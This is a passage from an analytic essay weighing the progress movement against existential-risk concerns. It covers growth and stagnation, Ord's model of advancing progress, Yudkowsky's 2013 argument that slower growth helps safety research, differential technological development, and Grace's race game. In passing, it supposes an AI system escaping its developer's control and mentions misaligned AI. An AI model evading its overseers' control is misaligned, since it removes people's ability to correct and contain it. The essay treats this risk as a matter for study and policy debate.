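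Physical limits would greatly reduce the value of faster growth. Suppose they let the economy grow another trillionfold and then hold it at that level for a billion years. The economy would reach the limit in about 1,400 years at 2% growth and about 935 years at 3%, so the higher rate would gain at most 460 years at the final level. Raising the chance of reaching that level by one in two million would be worth about as much.

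Crawford found the argument from physics better than the usual remark that the Earth is finite, but he didn't trust anyone to extrapolate so far. He suggested that people might find a way to travel faster than light, or that value might lie in how people arrange things rather than in how much matter they use. He also asked whether longtermists who refuse to discount future lives for being distant should at least discount their own forecasts. Daniel agreed that he couldn't be certain, but he thought the chance of being so wrong about physics was so small that relying on it would resemble Pascal's mugging. He thought a world with such different physics would probably be strange in many other ways too, and would give no particular reason to favour growth.

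Someone unsure whether to plan for centuries or for trillions of years could multiply each view's stakes by its probability, but the longer view would then take priority almost automatically. They could instead divide resources between the two views, as in a bargain between two parties. Daniel said an argument for this second approach was the most likely to persuade him to give a significant part of his income to the progress movement. It had not yet persuaded him, partly because he thought existential risk this century was high enough to come first even on a short horizon.

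### Stagnation as a political danger

Thiel's argument does not depend on how long the future is. According to Hartree, Thiel told an early effective altruism conference that continued stagnation in the rich world was "a one-way path to apocalypse". He argued that renewed innovation would at least give humanity a chance, despite the grave risk of drawing a "black ball". In Bostrom's metaphor, possible inventions are balls in an urn, and a black ball is one that destroys the civilisation that finds it. Hartree thinks Cowen also regards the political danger of stagnation as more immediate than most people who write about existential risk do.

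This fear usually rests on the idea that growth lets one group gain without another losing. If a group's share of national income falls by a tenth over ten years while the economy grows at 3% a year, the group still ends up about 21% richer. At 0.5% growth, it ends up about 5% poorer and has a reason to fight over the shares. Such fights could bring extremists to power or make a war between nuclear states more likely.

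An advocate of existential risk reduction has to take this argument seriously, because it makes stagnation a source of existential risk. But "one-way path" is much stronger than the reasoning supports. Slow growth has made politics bitter in many rich countries without destroying any of them, and nobody has shown how much a percentage point of growth changes the probability of a catastrophic war. AI that arrives soon could also end stagnation but make the political problem worse. If AI doubled national income over ten years, a group whose share fell by more than half would still end up poorer.

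### Why near AI changes few minds

Many in the progress movement are unmoved by short timelines, partly because they refuse to put probabilities on the consequences of advanced AI. In Collier and Crawford, Collier objects that calling those consequences unknowable is itself a strong claim, because it implies that no one can know whether the world is close to a radical transformation or to a few more centuries of business as usual. She points out that most arguments about AI risk start from existing technology and extend only years or decades ahead. Someone who thinks those arguments are bad is disagreeing about the evidence, and appealing to uncertainty does not settle that disagreement.

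Anyone who also makes long-range claims about growth can't easily avoid her objection, because a guess that civilisation has 700 years left is also a forecast, and it has much less evidence behind it than a forecast of what AI will do in 2030.

Cowen is impatient partly with people's attitude to uncertainty. Hartree quotes him telling an interviewer that uncertainty should not paralyse people, and that they have to choose between being "a builder or a nervous Nelly". But a commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* asks why Cowen does not address the fundamentals of the case for AI doom, and calls the position that doom is unlikely or unknown "really quite a weak argument".

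Cowen has also asked people who fear AI to make predictions that others can invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That supports their forecasts of how fast the AI industry would grow, but it isn't evidence about extinction. No investment can pay out if humanity goes extinct, so the lack of a profitable bet on extinction is weak evidence against the risk.

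Another reason is that many expect AI to spread slowly, even if the technology advances fast. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) presents a keynote in which Cowen argues that, because of human bottlenecks, AI will raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%. That extra half point would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, and about 28% larger after fifty. He thinks AI will change jobs and status radically without causing mass unemployment. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he says many jobs still require people, though total leisure time will probably rise.

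Evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the argument for slow adoption before disputing it. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to the quoted argument, such failures and regulators such as the American Food and Drug Administration limit the speed of adoption, and can be expected to keep it slow wherever the stakes are high.

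More capable AI may remove some of these limits. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how long general AI would take to spread through the economy. A company that adopts computers needs technicians and security experts, but the post suggests that general AI could do that work itself and even plan staff training. Its main argument for a delay of more than three years is regulation, which better technology does not remove.

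If Cowen is right about growth, reforming science funding will still be valuable after AI arrives, because AI will not become the main source of growth. But slow adoption delays AI's benefits much more than it reduces the danger. An AI system could help a terrorist design a pathogen, or escape its developer's control, even if no hospital has bought it. Someone can therefore accept Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth and still put the danger from AI first.

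### What has changed since 2024

Crawford has become much more impressed by what AI can do. In March 2026, after six weeks of building software with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, he wrote that it was "now impossible not to see that this is going to change the world". He had made a to-do app, a program that monitors websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter by directing AI agents instead of writing the code himself. He expected teams of agents to do the work of an entire software firm within a year or so. Work in law, accounting and consulting that once took weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars could likewise take hours and cost hundreds. He saw memory as the biggest limitation, since the systems could not learn on the job as a person does.

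Crawford's view of the danger has also become more definite. In 2021 he was unsure how anyone could make a technology safe before it was invented. By 2024 he wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for more dangerous ones. In a February 2026 digest he discussed *The Hot Mess of AI*, Anthropic research suggesting that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated such accidents, but he doubted that the finding would hold as AI became more coherent, and he found the older fear of misaligned AI no less worrying than before. The same digest reproduced a long warning from Chris Painter, who works on preparing for general AI, that the world is not prepared and that tests of dangerous capabilities are falling behind the capabilities.

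None of this has led Crawford to put existential risk first. He still pictures a future in which AI does the work and people get promoted to management and eventually to governance. In his 2025 chapter *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he places AI in a long history of growth that improves the means of further growth. He seems to have changed his mind about how soon AI will transform the economy, and he takes the risk seriously, but he sees both as problems for the progress movement to solve.

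Cowen's emphasis has shifted less visibly. He called AI announcements in February 2026 "some kind of turning point", but in June he still predicted only half a percentage point of extra growth. He also described AI as "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. If he is right, an AI slowdown would cause harm that people could feel within a few years when their government has borrowed on the assumption of future growth.

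### Whether progress brings the end closer

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord questions the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that more progress would at least be good if nothing had to be given up for it. He models a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals permanently a year ahead of where they would have been. Because the quality of life generally rises over time, people in almost every later year are better off. But humanity will not last for ever, so whether the advance is good overall also depends on what happens when humanity ends.

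Suppose humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance because an asteroid strikes. Advancing progress by one year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the quality reached by the end. If life in that final period is ten times as good as now, the net gain equals nine years at today's quality.

Suppose instead that humanity's end depends on progress itself, for instance because humanity eventually invents a weapon that destroys it. Reaching every stage a year sooner then means reaching the weapon a year sooner. Humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

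Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of life *t* years from now and *T* the time of the end. Without the burst of progress, the total value is the area under *q* from 0 to *T*. With the burst and a fixed end, it is the area from 1 to *T* + 1. If the end also comes a year earlier, it is the area from 1 to *T*. The shape of the curve in between doesn't affect the comparison, however steeply life improves.

Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved lives without showing that it is worth advancing, because their evidence does not establish whether advancing it also brings humanity's end closer. Economists tend to miss this problem because they often assume that the future is infinite or give less weight to future well-being. Ord compares the infinite future to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's gains are borrowed from the next and never have to be repaid. He does not claim that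 progress is bad, and he takes no view on which kind of ending is more likely.

He also suggests how the case for progress could still hold. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, so advancing progress is worthwhile on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. If they are only twice as good, the chance has to exceed 50%.

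Defenders of progress can also argue that faster progress would protect humanity sooner from natural disasters and so lengthen its future. Ord would welcome a good argument that progress lengthens humanity's future, but he doubts that natural disasters can provide one. The fossil record suggests that the risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in a thousand per century, while technology has created larger dangers. Growth models in which wealth pays for safety give another reason to think that faster progress would lengthen humanity's future.

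Thiel's fear of political collapse leads to another reply, that the world needs steady growth to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but the argument supports raising growth from 2%, and perhaps not from 5%. If progress does bring humanity's end forward, the argument shows at most that humanity has to accept a shorter future to avoid an even earlier collapse.

Advancing everything at once is also probably impossible. Real policies speed up medicine, computing or institutions by different amounts. Ord accepts this and uses it to argue against general enthusiasm for progress. He argues that if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, then advancing the remaining parts must be more harmful than advancing everything.

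Ord's model leaves most of Crawford's case intact. Ord says it does not undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, or that people should protect progress if it is fragile. He disputes the further claim that an extra year of progress is always an improvement.

The model assumes that progress can change when humanity ends but not the course of events. If AI were certain to destroy humanity ten years after some discovery, making the discovery a year earlier would bring extinction only one year closer. But faster progress could also affect whether AI destroys humanity at all, and when AI is near, this matters most. Suppose survival would bring 10,000 years at ten times the present quality of life. If reaching AI a year sooner raised the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would equal 100 years at the present quality of life, far more than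 the nine gained in the case where the end date is fixed.

### How long stagnation could last

Longtermists mostly doubt that stagnation would last long enough to be as bad as extinction. A century without growth would be terrible for the people who lived through it. But if the future lasts a billion years, a century's delay would only be as bad as a one-in-ten-million increase in extinction risk.

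A worldwide standstill lasting centuries would also be hard to maintain, because every country would have to stop. Applied Divinity Studies observed that in the past, more aggressive competitors came to dominate anyone who chose to stagnate. The same pressure still exists. If American culture turned against technology, China could carry on.

Stagnation could still happen without anyone choosing it. If each new idea takes more research than the last and the world's population stops growing, progress may slow in every country at once, and competition between countries would not help. This is the best argument for expecting a very long stagnation, but it is also the one that AI arriving soon would weaken most, because computers could then do researchers' work. Someone who expects such AI within ten years therefore has little reason to fear centuries of stagnation from this cause, and even someone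 who expects it in a hundred years should expect the stagnation to end when it arrives.

The progress movement can answer that societies rarely stand still, and that a long slowdown may turn into decline. A poorer world with weaker institutions would cope worse with a pandemic or a war, and might handle the arrival of AI badly. That is a good reason to protect research and government from decay during the next ten years, but it doesn't show that raising the growth rate matters more than making AI safe.

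### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

The two sides agree most about nuclear power. Collier, who speaks for effective altruism in Collier and Crawford, calls American overregulation of nuclear power a terrible policy mistake. Crawford wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to "actually approve some nuclear power".

Collier traces the mistake to the antinuclear movement of the 1970s, which grew partly out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and the fallout from testing them. Those fears then spread to power stations. She concludes that people who draw attention to a real risk cannot easily control how strongly the public responds, and she can easily imagine her own side, the campaigners against AI risk, making the same misstep.

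Crawford's objections to many AI proposals follow the same pattern. He opposes new agencies that would have to approve AI systems before release, especially if they saw their job as ensuring that systems were "proven safe". He also opposes licences for computer chips or training runs, and the worldwide surveillance needed to enforce them. His preferred model is Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that began testing electrical and building products in the late nineteenth century. He credits its engineers' years of work on tests and standards with making a dramatic reduction in fires possible. Collier is less hostile to regulators and says that competent ones have benefited the aviation industry.

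Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison for AI, because a country that has blocked reactors for fifty years can still build them, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This difference justifies more caution about AI than about power stations, but it does not make every precaution worthwhile. The nuclear example counts most heavily against demands for proof of safety that no developer could ever meet. It counts much less against requiring AI systems to pass specific tests before release, and Crawford himself wants developers to carry out such tests.

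## The case that slower progress gives safety research more time

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) wondered whether slow growth, which the progress movement treats as a problem to solve, might be good. He thought it might give researchers more years to work out how to build "Friendly AI" (FAI), his name for very powerful AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

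### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky had nothing against growth as such. He had grown up thinking of it as perhaps the main difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought "growth is good" would be an excellent approximation if technology were going to advance steadily. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI and unfriendly AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

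1. Whether the long-run future goes well depends mainly on which kind of AI comes first.
2. Friendly AI needs a long chain of insights, each building on the last. Researchers need a theory of how an AI can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, and perhaps also a way to give it the right goals to begin with.
3. Unfriendly AI needs fewer such insights. Developers can put it together from many separate pieces, and raw computing power helps them more.
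4. Faster growth brings more researchers and more computers to both kinds of work, but unfriendly AI gains more from them.
5. Slower growth therefore improves the chance that Friendly AI comes first.

The argument depends on the difference between serial work, which must be done in sequence, and parallel work, which people can divide among themselves. If a project requires ten years of serial work and 90 person-years of parallel work, ten people would need 19 years to finish it and a hundred would need about 11, but even a million would need at least ten. If safety research is mostly serial, adding researchers can't make up for lost years. In 2013, Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035, which was then 22 years away and is now nine.

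He expected the objection that a richer world would have more money and more geniuses for safety research. He answered that it would also have more of both for AI in general, and that on his assumptions the rest of the field would make better use of them. He responded similarly to the hope that faster science would bring ways to enhance human intelligence, saying that faster science would also bring unfriendly AI sooner.

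Yudkowsky asked whether a good person who comes across a chance to raise economic growth should take it. He did not propose slowing the world economy on purpose. He thought such efforts would have very small effects and that many would be risky. He had some ideas for raising growth, including a road network of electric robotic cars, but he was reluctant to promote anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded.

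### A toy model

Suppose that building transformative AI takes 100 units of work and making it safe takes 60. Each step of safety research depends so heavily on earlier steps that only 3 units can be done a year, however many people want to join. If a fast economy does 10 units of AI work a year, AI arrives after ten years with the safety work half done. If a slow economy does 5 units a year, AI arrives after twenty years, just as the safety work is finished.

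This result depends on the slow economy leaving safety research alone. The table shows what happens if it doesn't:

| Safety work per year, fast economy | Safety work per year, slow economy | Finished when AI arrives, fast | Finished when AI arrives, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| 6 | 3 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60 |

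If safety research runs at 6 units a year in the fast economy and 3 in the slow one, AI arrives later in the slow economy, but researchers finish the same amount of safety work first. If the slowdown leads donors to stop paying for safety while companies go on building AI, it makes things worse. In general, if safety work runs at *s* units a year and AI work at *a*, researchers finish 100 × *s*/*a* units of safety work before AI arrives. A slowdown helps only when it cuts *a* by a larger percentage than *s*.

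The limit of 3 units a year also matters. As long as safety research can absorb more people, a donor who doubles the field's budget can achieve as much as a recession that halves the speed of AI work, without making anyone poorer. In 2013 the field was tiny, and one commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that semiconductor research was saturated with money while Friendly AI research wasn't. This suggested that money would have been a better remedy than delay.

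### Whether growth favours parallel work

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepted in 2013 that safety research might be more serial than other AI research, but argued that growth affects the two in the opposite way to what Yudkowsky described. If productivity rises and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then complete a chain of steps that would otherwise have taken several people, each of whom would first have had to learn the subject. Even robotic cars and better coffee cup lids give researchers more time to think. On this view, growth is like slowing down the clock, because people can do more before any given year.

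Grace's argument shows that *s* can rise when the economy speeds up, but not that it rises as much as *a*. A mathematician with a robotic car may gain an hour a day, whereas an AI company in a booming economy can hire ten times as many engineers. Grace is right if growth mostly makes each researcher more productive, but Yudkowsky is right if it mostly draws more people and computers into AI. Another commenter added that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide work that looks serial, so extra people may help safety research more than Yudkowsky assumed.

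### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who became a leading researcher on AI alignment, objected that Yudkowsky's argument depends on too many uncertain claims. He counted five: the future depends mostly on whether AI is friendly; the decisive moment will come quite soon, with relevant work already under way; the outcome depends mainly on a theory of stable goals; that theory is difficult mainly because much of the work must be done in sequence; and a 1% boost to the economy this year would noticeably change how parallel AI research is. Christiano thought none of these was more likely than not, and he put the probability that all five are true at less than 1%.

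He also thought the effect would be tiny even if the story were true, guessing that each year of 1% higher productivity would make the future 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that the story is true, the expected damage is 0.00002%. He expected other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, to outweigh that by several orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even one that has already happened, such as the Moon landing. He did not see why the timing mattered, and he treated the two claims about theory and serial depth as one, with odds between 2:1 and 4:1 in its favour. He gave odds of 5:1 or 10:1 that the goals of advanced AI will decide the future, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI work. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives his argument a probability of roughly 50% to 66%,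 compared with Christiano's figure of less than 1%.

Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky expected a single project to improve its own AI so quickly that it left the world behind. If he is right, little matters except whether that project has the right theory. Christiano thought such a sudden takeoff unlikely. If AI develops more gradually and in many places, the quality of governments, universities and international relations also matters, and growth affects all of these.

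Christiano also argued that faster growth has benefits. It speeds up the things people are trying to do, but speeds up wars, accidents and natural disasters less or not at all, so a fast-growing world reaches any given technology after fewer wars. He argued that better education and public debate should also make someone choosing between running a dangerous AI and waiting more likely to wait. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would only bring that person to the same decision after fewer years of thought. He admitted that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though he did not yet reject it.

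This exchange weakens Christiano's probability estimate more than his estimate of the size of the effect. Yudkowsky wanted to know only whether growth helps or harms, and even a small effect would answer that. Someone deciding whether to give up a career in growth policy also needs to know how large the effect is, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had more than a guess.

### Poorer societies may take more risks

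Several commenters thought that a slow economy would make people handle AI worse. In a slump, democratic voters may accept more technological risk to restore growth, and may be less willing to listen to cautious dissenters or fund their work. A new cold war between the United States and China would slow the world economy while accelerating research on military technology. One participant would much rather face advanced AI with high growth and total peace than with low growth and war, because a company may be content with an AI that works as a tool, while a nation at war may not be.

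Yudkowsky doubted that moderately slower growth leads to world wars. He also pointed out that many rich people and friendly nations were not adopting the policies he wanted, so wealth and good relations were not enough. Both replies are reasonable, but growth always slows for a reason, and the cause may matter more than the slowdown. For example, a trade war and a shorter working week could each reduce growth by a percentage point but have opposite effects on an AI arms race.

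Short timelines also make slower economic growth much less useful for delaying AI. Suppose building AI takes a fixed amount of research, and the world always spends the same share of its output on that research. If AI is forty years away with growth at 3% a year, cutting growth to 2% delays it by more than six years. If AI is ten years away, the same cut delays it by only about five months, because the economy has little time to fall behind. By the tenth year, the world economy would be about 9% smaller than it would have been at 3% growth, and the world would have lost about half a year's output in total.

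Suppose an extra year of preparation lowers the existential risk from AI by one percentage point, which is a generous assumption. Five extra months would then lower it by about 0.4 points. Ten years of weak growth would cancel that benefit if they raised the existential risk from war or reckless politics by the same amount.

The real delay could easily be shorter, because spending on AI doesn't have to follow the rest of the economy. One commenter in 2013 thought computing had so much momentum that only an extremely large downturn would slow it. Another recalled that Thiel regards the computer industry as the exception to stagnation. So someone can accept every premise about serial work and still see little benefit in a weak economy over the next ten years.

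### Which premises still fit

Yudkowsky meant mathematical theory when he wrote about safety, but much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working AI systems. In Collier and Crawford, Collier mentions better safety evaluations and methods for getting useful work out of AIs that may be dangerous. Teams can test different systems for different dangers at the same time, so this work is much easier to do in parallel than proving theorems about self-improvement.

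Some safety research still has to be done in sequence. Researchers may have to understand one puzzling behaviour before they can ask sensible questions about the next. Training people takes years, and so does writing a technical standard that companies accept. Yudkowsky's claim about computing power has partly held up, since developers of advanced AI use enormous amounts of it. But safety researchers who experiment on large systems also need a lot, so computing power now helps both groups.

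The experimental approach needs time for a different reason, which is that some safety work can't begin until there is an AI system to test. Suppose that in the toy model the last 20 of the 60 units of safety work can begin only when AI work has reached 80 units. Safety researchers then have two years left in the fast economy, enough to complete 6 of the 20 units, and four years in the slow economy, enough to complete 12. The slow economy, which previously allowed just enough time for all the safety work, now leaves it 8 units short. To finish in time, AI work has to slow to 3 units a year over its last 20 units.

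Extra time helps safety research most at a late stage, when researchers can study something close to the dangerous system. Slow economic growth is a poor way to provide that time because it spreads the delay over all the earlier years and every other industry.

### Choosing which technologies to speed up

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already suggested a more selective approach, starting from the difficulty of banning a technology that promises large profits. With many independent countries and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop it anyway, at least if it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a tiny self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment, since one breach could be fatal.

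Governments and funders can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a technology neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country developed it.

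The order in which technologies arrive can affect the total risk, even if they all arrive eventually. Bostrom therefore wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence either way, but a safe superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose each carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a safe superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and 19% if nanotechnology does.

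The calculation changes if waiting makes AI safer. Suppose the risk from AI is 30% if it comes first, and the risk from nanotechnology is 10% if that comes first. Letting nanotechnology come first is then better if the extra years bring the risk from AI below about 22%. Bostrom's 2002 ordering did not account for this possibility, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on it. People who agree on differential technological development in principle can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up AI or slow it down.

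Far-UVC light is a less controversial example from biology. This type of ultraviolet light kills airborne germs but barely penetrates human skin, so lamps could run while people are in the room. Collier values it as a defence against pandemics, especially engineered ones that might be far deadlier than natural diseases. Crawford hopes it could nearly eliminate respiratory disease. When discussing who might fund a study of it, Collier guessed that the progress movement would be interested because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity. About two days later, Crawford made the same point on Twitter.

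The other example is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies, and screening software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Crawford supports efforts such as SecureDNA, a project led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Screening hardly affects ordinary research, but it shares a weakness with Bostrom's leaky bans, because someone who wants to build a pathogen needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Far-UVC doesn't have this weakness, because it gives some protection to each building where it is installed, even if other buildings lack it.

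Protective technologies may also need help because the market undervalues them. A company that installs far-UVC lamps pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people its employees would otherwise have infected. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, treats this kind of problem as central and describes the task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, crucially including its market, with differential technological development.

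AI is a harder case, because methods that make it safer often make it more useful too. In the toy model, a method that speeds up AI is still worth having if it speeds up safety research by a larger percentage. Suppose a new way of understanding what happens inside AI systems speeds up safety research by 50% and AI work by 10%. AI arrives sooner, after about nine years, but researchers finish 41 units of safety work by then instead of 30. If the percentages were reversed, they would finish only 22. But researchers rarely know these percentages before they publish.

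### Crawford's objection

Crawford accepts that people can and should steer technology. In Collier and Crawford, he doubts how often they know enough to do it well, because they have to know which technologies will do more good than harm and which programmes will actually promote them. He thinks Esvelt's work on biology shows that good answers are sometimes possible. But he hears far more advocacy of differential technological development in the abstract than detailed analysis of what to do in a specific field. He thinks this lack of analysis is why calls to steer technology so easily become calls to stop it.

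Far-UVC and DNA screening avoid the part of his objection about prediction. People can tell that cleaner air would help without knowing which pathogen will cause the next pandemic, and they can buy sensors without first ranking every technology by its long-run effects. Forecasting matters much more when a policy aims to delay something, because a mistaken delay deprives people of benefits.

Crawford's complaint about the slide into calls to stop is weaker. Half of Bostrom's original definition was about slowing dangerous technologies, so a proposal to slow AI is an ordinary application of the idea, as long as its advocates say which AI they mean and what would let development continue. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford himself called technological progress good by default, but thought a short moratorium on a field could sometimes make sense while researchers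 sorted out a safety problem. He said this had already happened once or twice in genetics.

### Slowing AI alone

By the end of 2022, some people who feared AI were ready to consider slowing it directly. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people around her had long dismissed the idea, though many of them agreed that one shouldn't actively speed AI up. She found it inconsistent that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet thought it delusional to ask a large number of people not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, but her first guess was "probably".

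Grace used "slowing down" for three things. AI progress could slow across the board, for instance because funding fell. Researchers could move from riskier projects to other work, such as understanding existing systems before building larger ones. Or developers could stop building a certain kind of system until they had strong reasons to think it safe. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replied that these were very different activities and that many were already happening. He preferred to reserve the term for reducing the rate at which the world's AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them.

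The distinction matters for the progress movement because a general cut in AI funding would also delay tools for medicine or teaching, while a halt to one kind of system might not affect most of them. None of the three requires a weaker economy, so the worry that poorer societies take more risks applies much less.

Grace disputed the common view that valuable technologies are impossible to hold back by listing technologies that countries have restrained out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. China imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies. Different countries often reached similar rules without a treaty.

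Grace also argued that the economic pressure to develop a technology can be surprisingly weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but no one seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

These examples are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is wise. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If an effective vaccine had been possible from the start, thirty years of delay could have caused up to 15 million deaths. Grace says much of this caution was probably excessive. Her list also contains few technologies that promised a country military dominance. It includes nuclear weapons,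 but nine countries now have them.

### When racing makes sense

The usual argument against slowing AI is that someone less careful will build it first. Grace tested this argument with a simple game in which two players each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

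Now suppose the players are building AI, and if either builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the AI is safe, the payoffs are the same as before. If the rival holds back, a player can expect to lose one unit by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, the player can expect to lose six units by building and ten by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building.

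The same payoffs determine the best choice for any probability of disaster, *p*. Building alone brings 9 − 20*p* units on average, which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. If the rival builds, building too brings −1 − 10*p* units on average. When *p* is below 90%, that is better than losing ten units by holding back.

| Chance that AI destroys everything | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
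|---|---|---|
| below 45% | build | build |
| 45% to 90% | build | hold back |
| above 90% | hold back | hold back |

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. That is within the 5–10% range she reports as the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Two players who both hold that estimate may therefore have good reason to hold back together.

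The upper threshold stays at 90% however bad extinction is. In this game, a second builder does not add to the danger, so a player whose rival is already building faces the same chance of extinction whether or not it builds too. Agreeing about the danger is therefore not enough, and each side also needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

A real race probably adds to the danger, because it leaves both sides less time for safety. Grace's more detailed model lets the players divide their effort between speed and safety, and assumes that half of each player's safety work benefits the other. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. That player should still choose safety, because its work would bring the rival's AI halfway to full safety, which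 is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI. Grace admits that the model probably isn't very good and that other plausible numbers would reverse the conclusion. The example still undermines the assumption that a careful developer must race whenever a careless one does.

A slowdown that affects only careful developers is still a bad idea. Suppose that in the toy model a careful company works at 10 units a year and a reckless one at 8. If the careful company slows to 5, AI arrives after 12.5 years instead of 10, and researchers finish 37.5 units of safety work instead of 30. But the reckless company now builds AI first, and it may not use the researchers' findings.

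Limits on computing power could slow both companies, and Grace lists regulating its production and trade as an option. AI differs from the technologies that made Bostrom doubt bans, because advanced AI chips come from a few very large factories. This still has to be weighed against Crawford's objection to licensing chips, since a system that tracked them all could give governments powers they would keep long after the danger had passed.

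## The case that faster progress lowers total risk

A slowdown that gives safety researchers ten more years also leaves ten more years in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue for faster progress on this basis. If the world is already dangerous, staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too, so even someone who cares only about humanity's survival may have reason to want faster progress.

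*Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), a first draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the working paper *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) both model a society that chooses how to divide its research and labour between consumption and safety. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run, unless risk rises so steeply with the size of the economy that nothing can prevent a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner wrote in a popular article, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

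In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) simplified the earlier model so that technology grows by itself and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They also added the danger of developing new technology, which Trammell had admitted the earlier model left out. They concluded that the supposed trade-off between technological development and survival is "typically illusory".

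The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) claims, more cautiously, that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster development raises consumption without raising total risk until growth reaches that rate. Beyond it, people have to choose between higher consumption and lower risk, so the case for speed depends on whether technological growth is now below or above that rate.

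### State risk and transition risk

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Part of it is state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear weapons. The rest is transition risk, which people incur once, when they introduce a new technology, such as by switching on an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Waiting ten years adds ten years of state risk but leaves the transition risk of a future invention unchanged, unless people use the time to make the invention safer.

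If *δ*(*t*) is the hazard rate at time *t*, the cumulative hazard *X* is the area under its curve, and *P* is the probability that a catastrophe ever happens:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*t*) d*t*

*P* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

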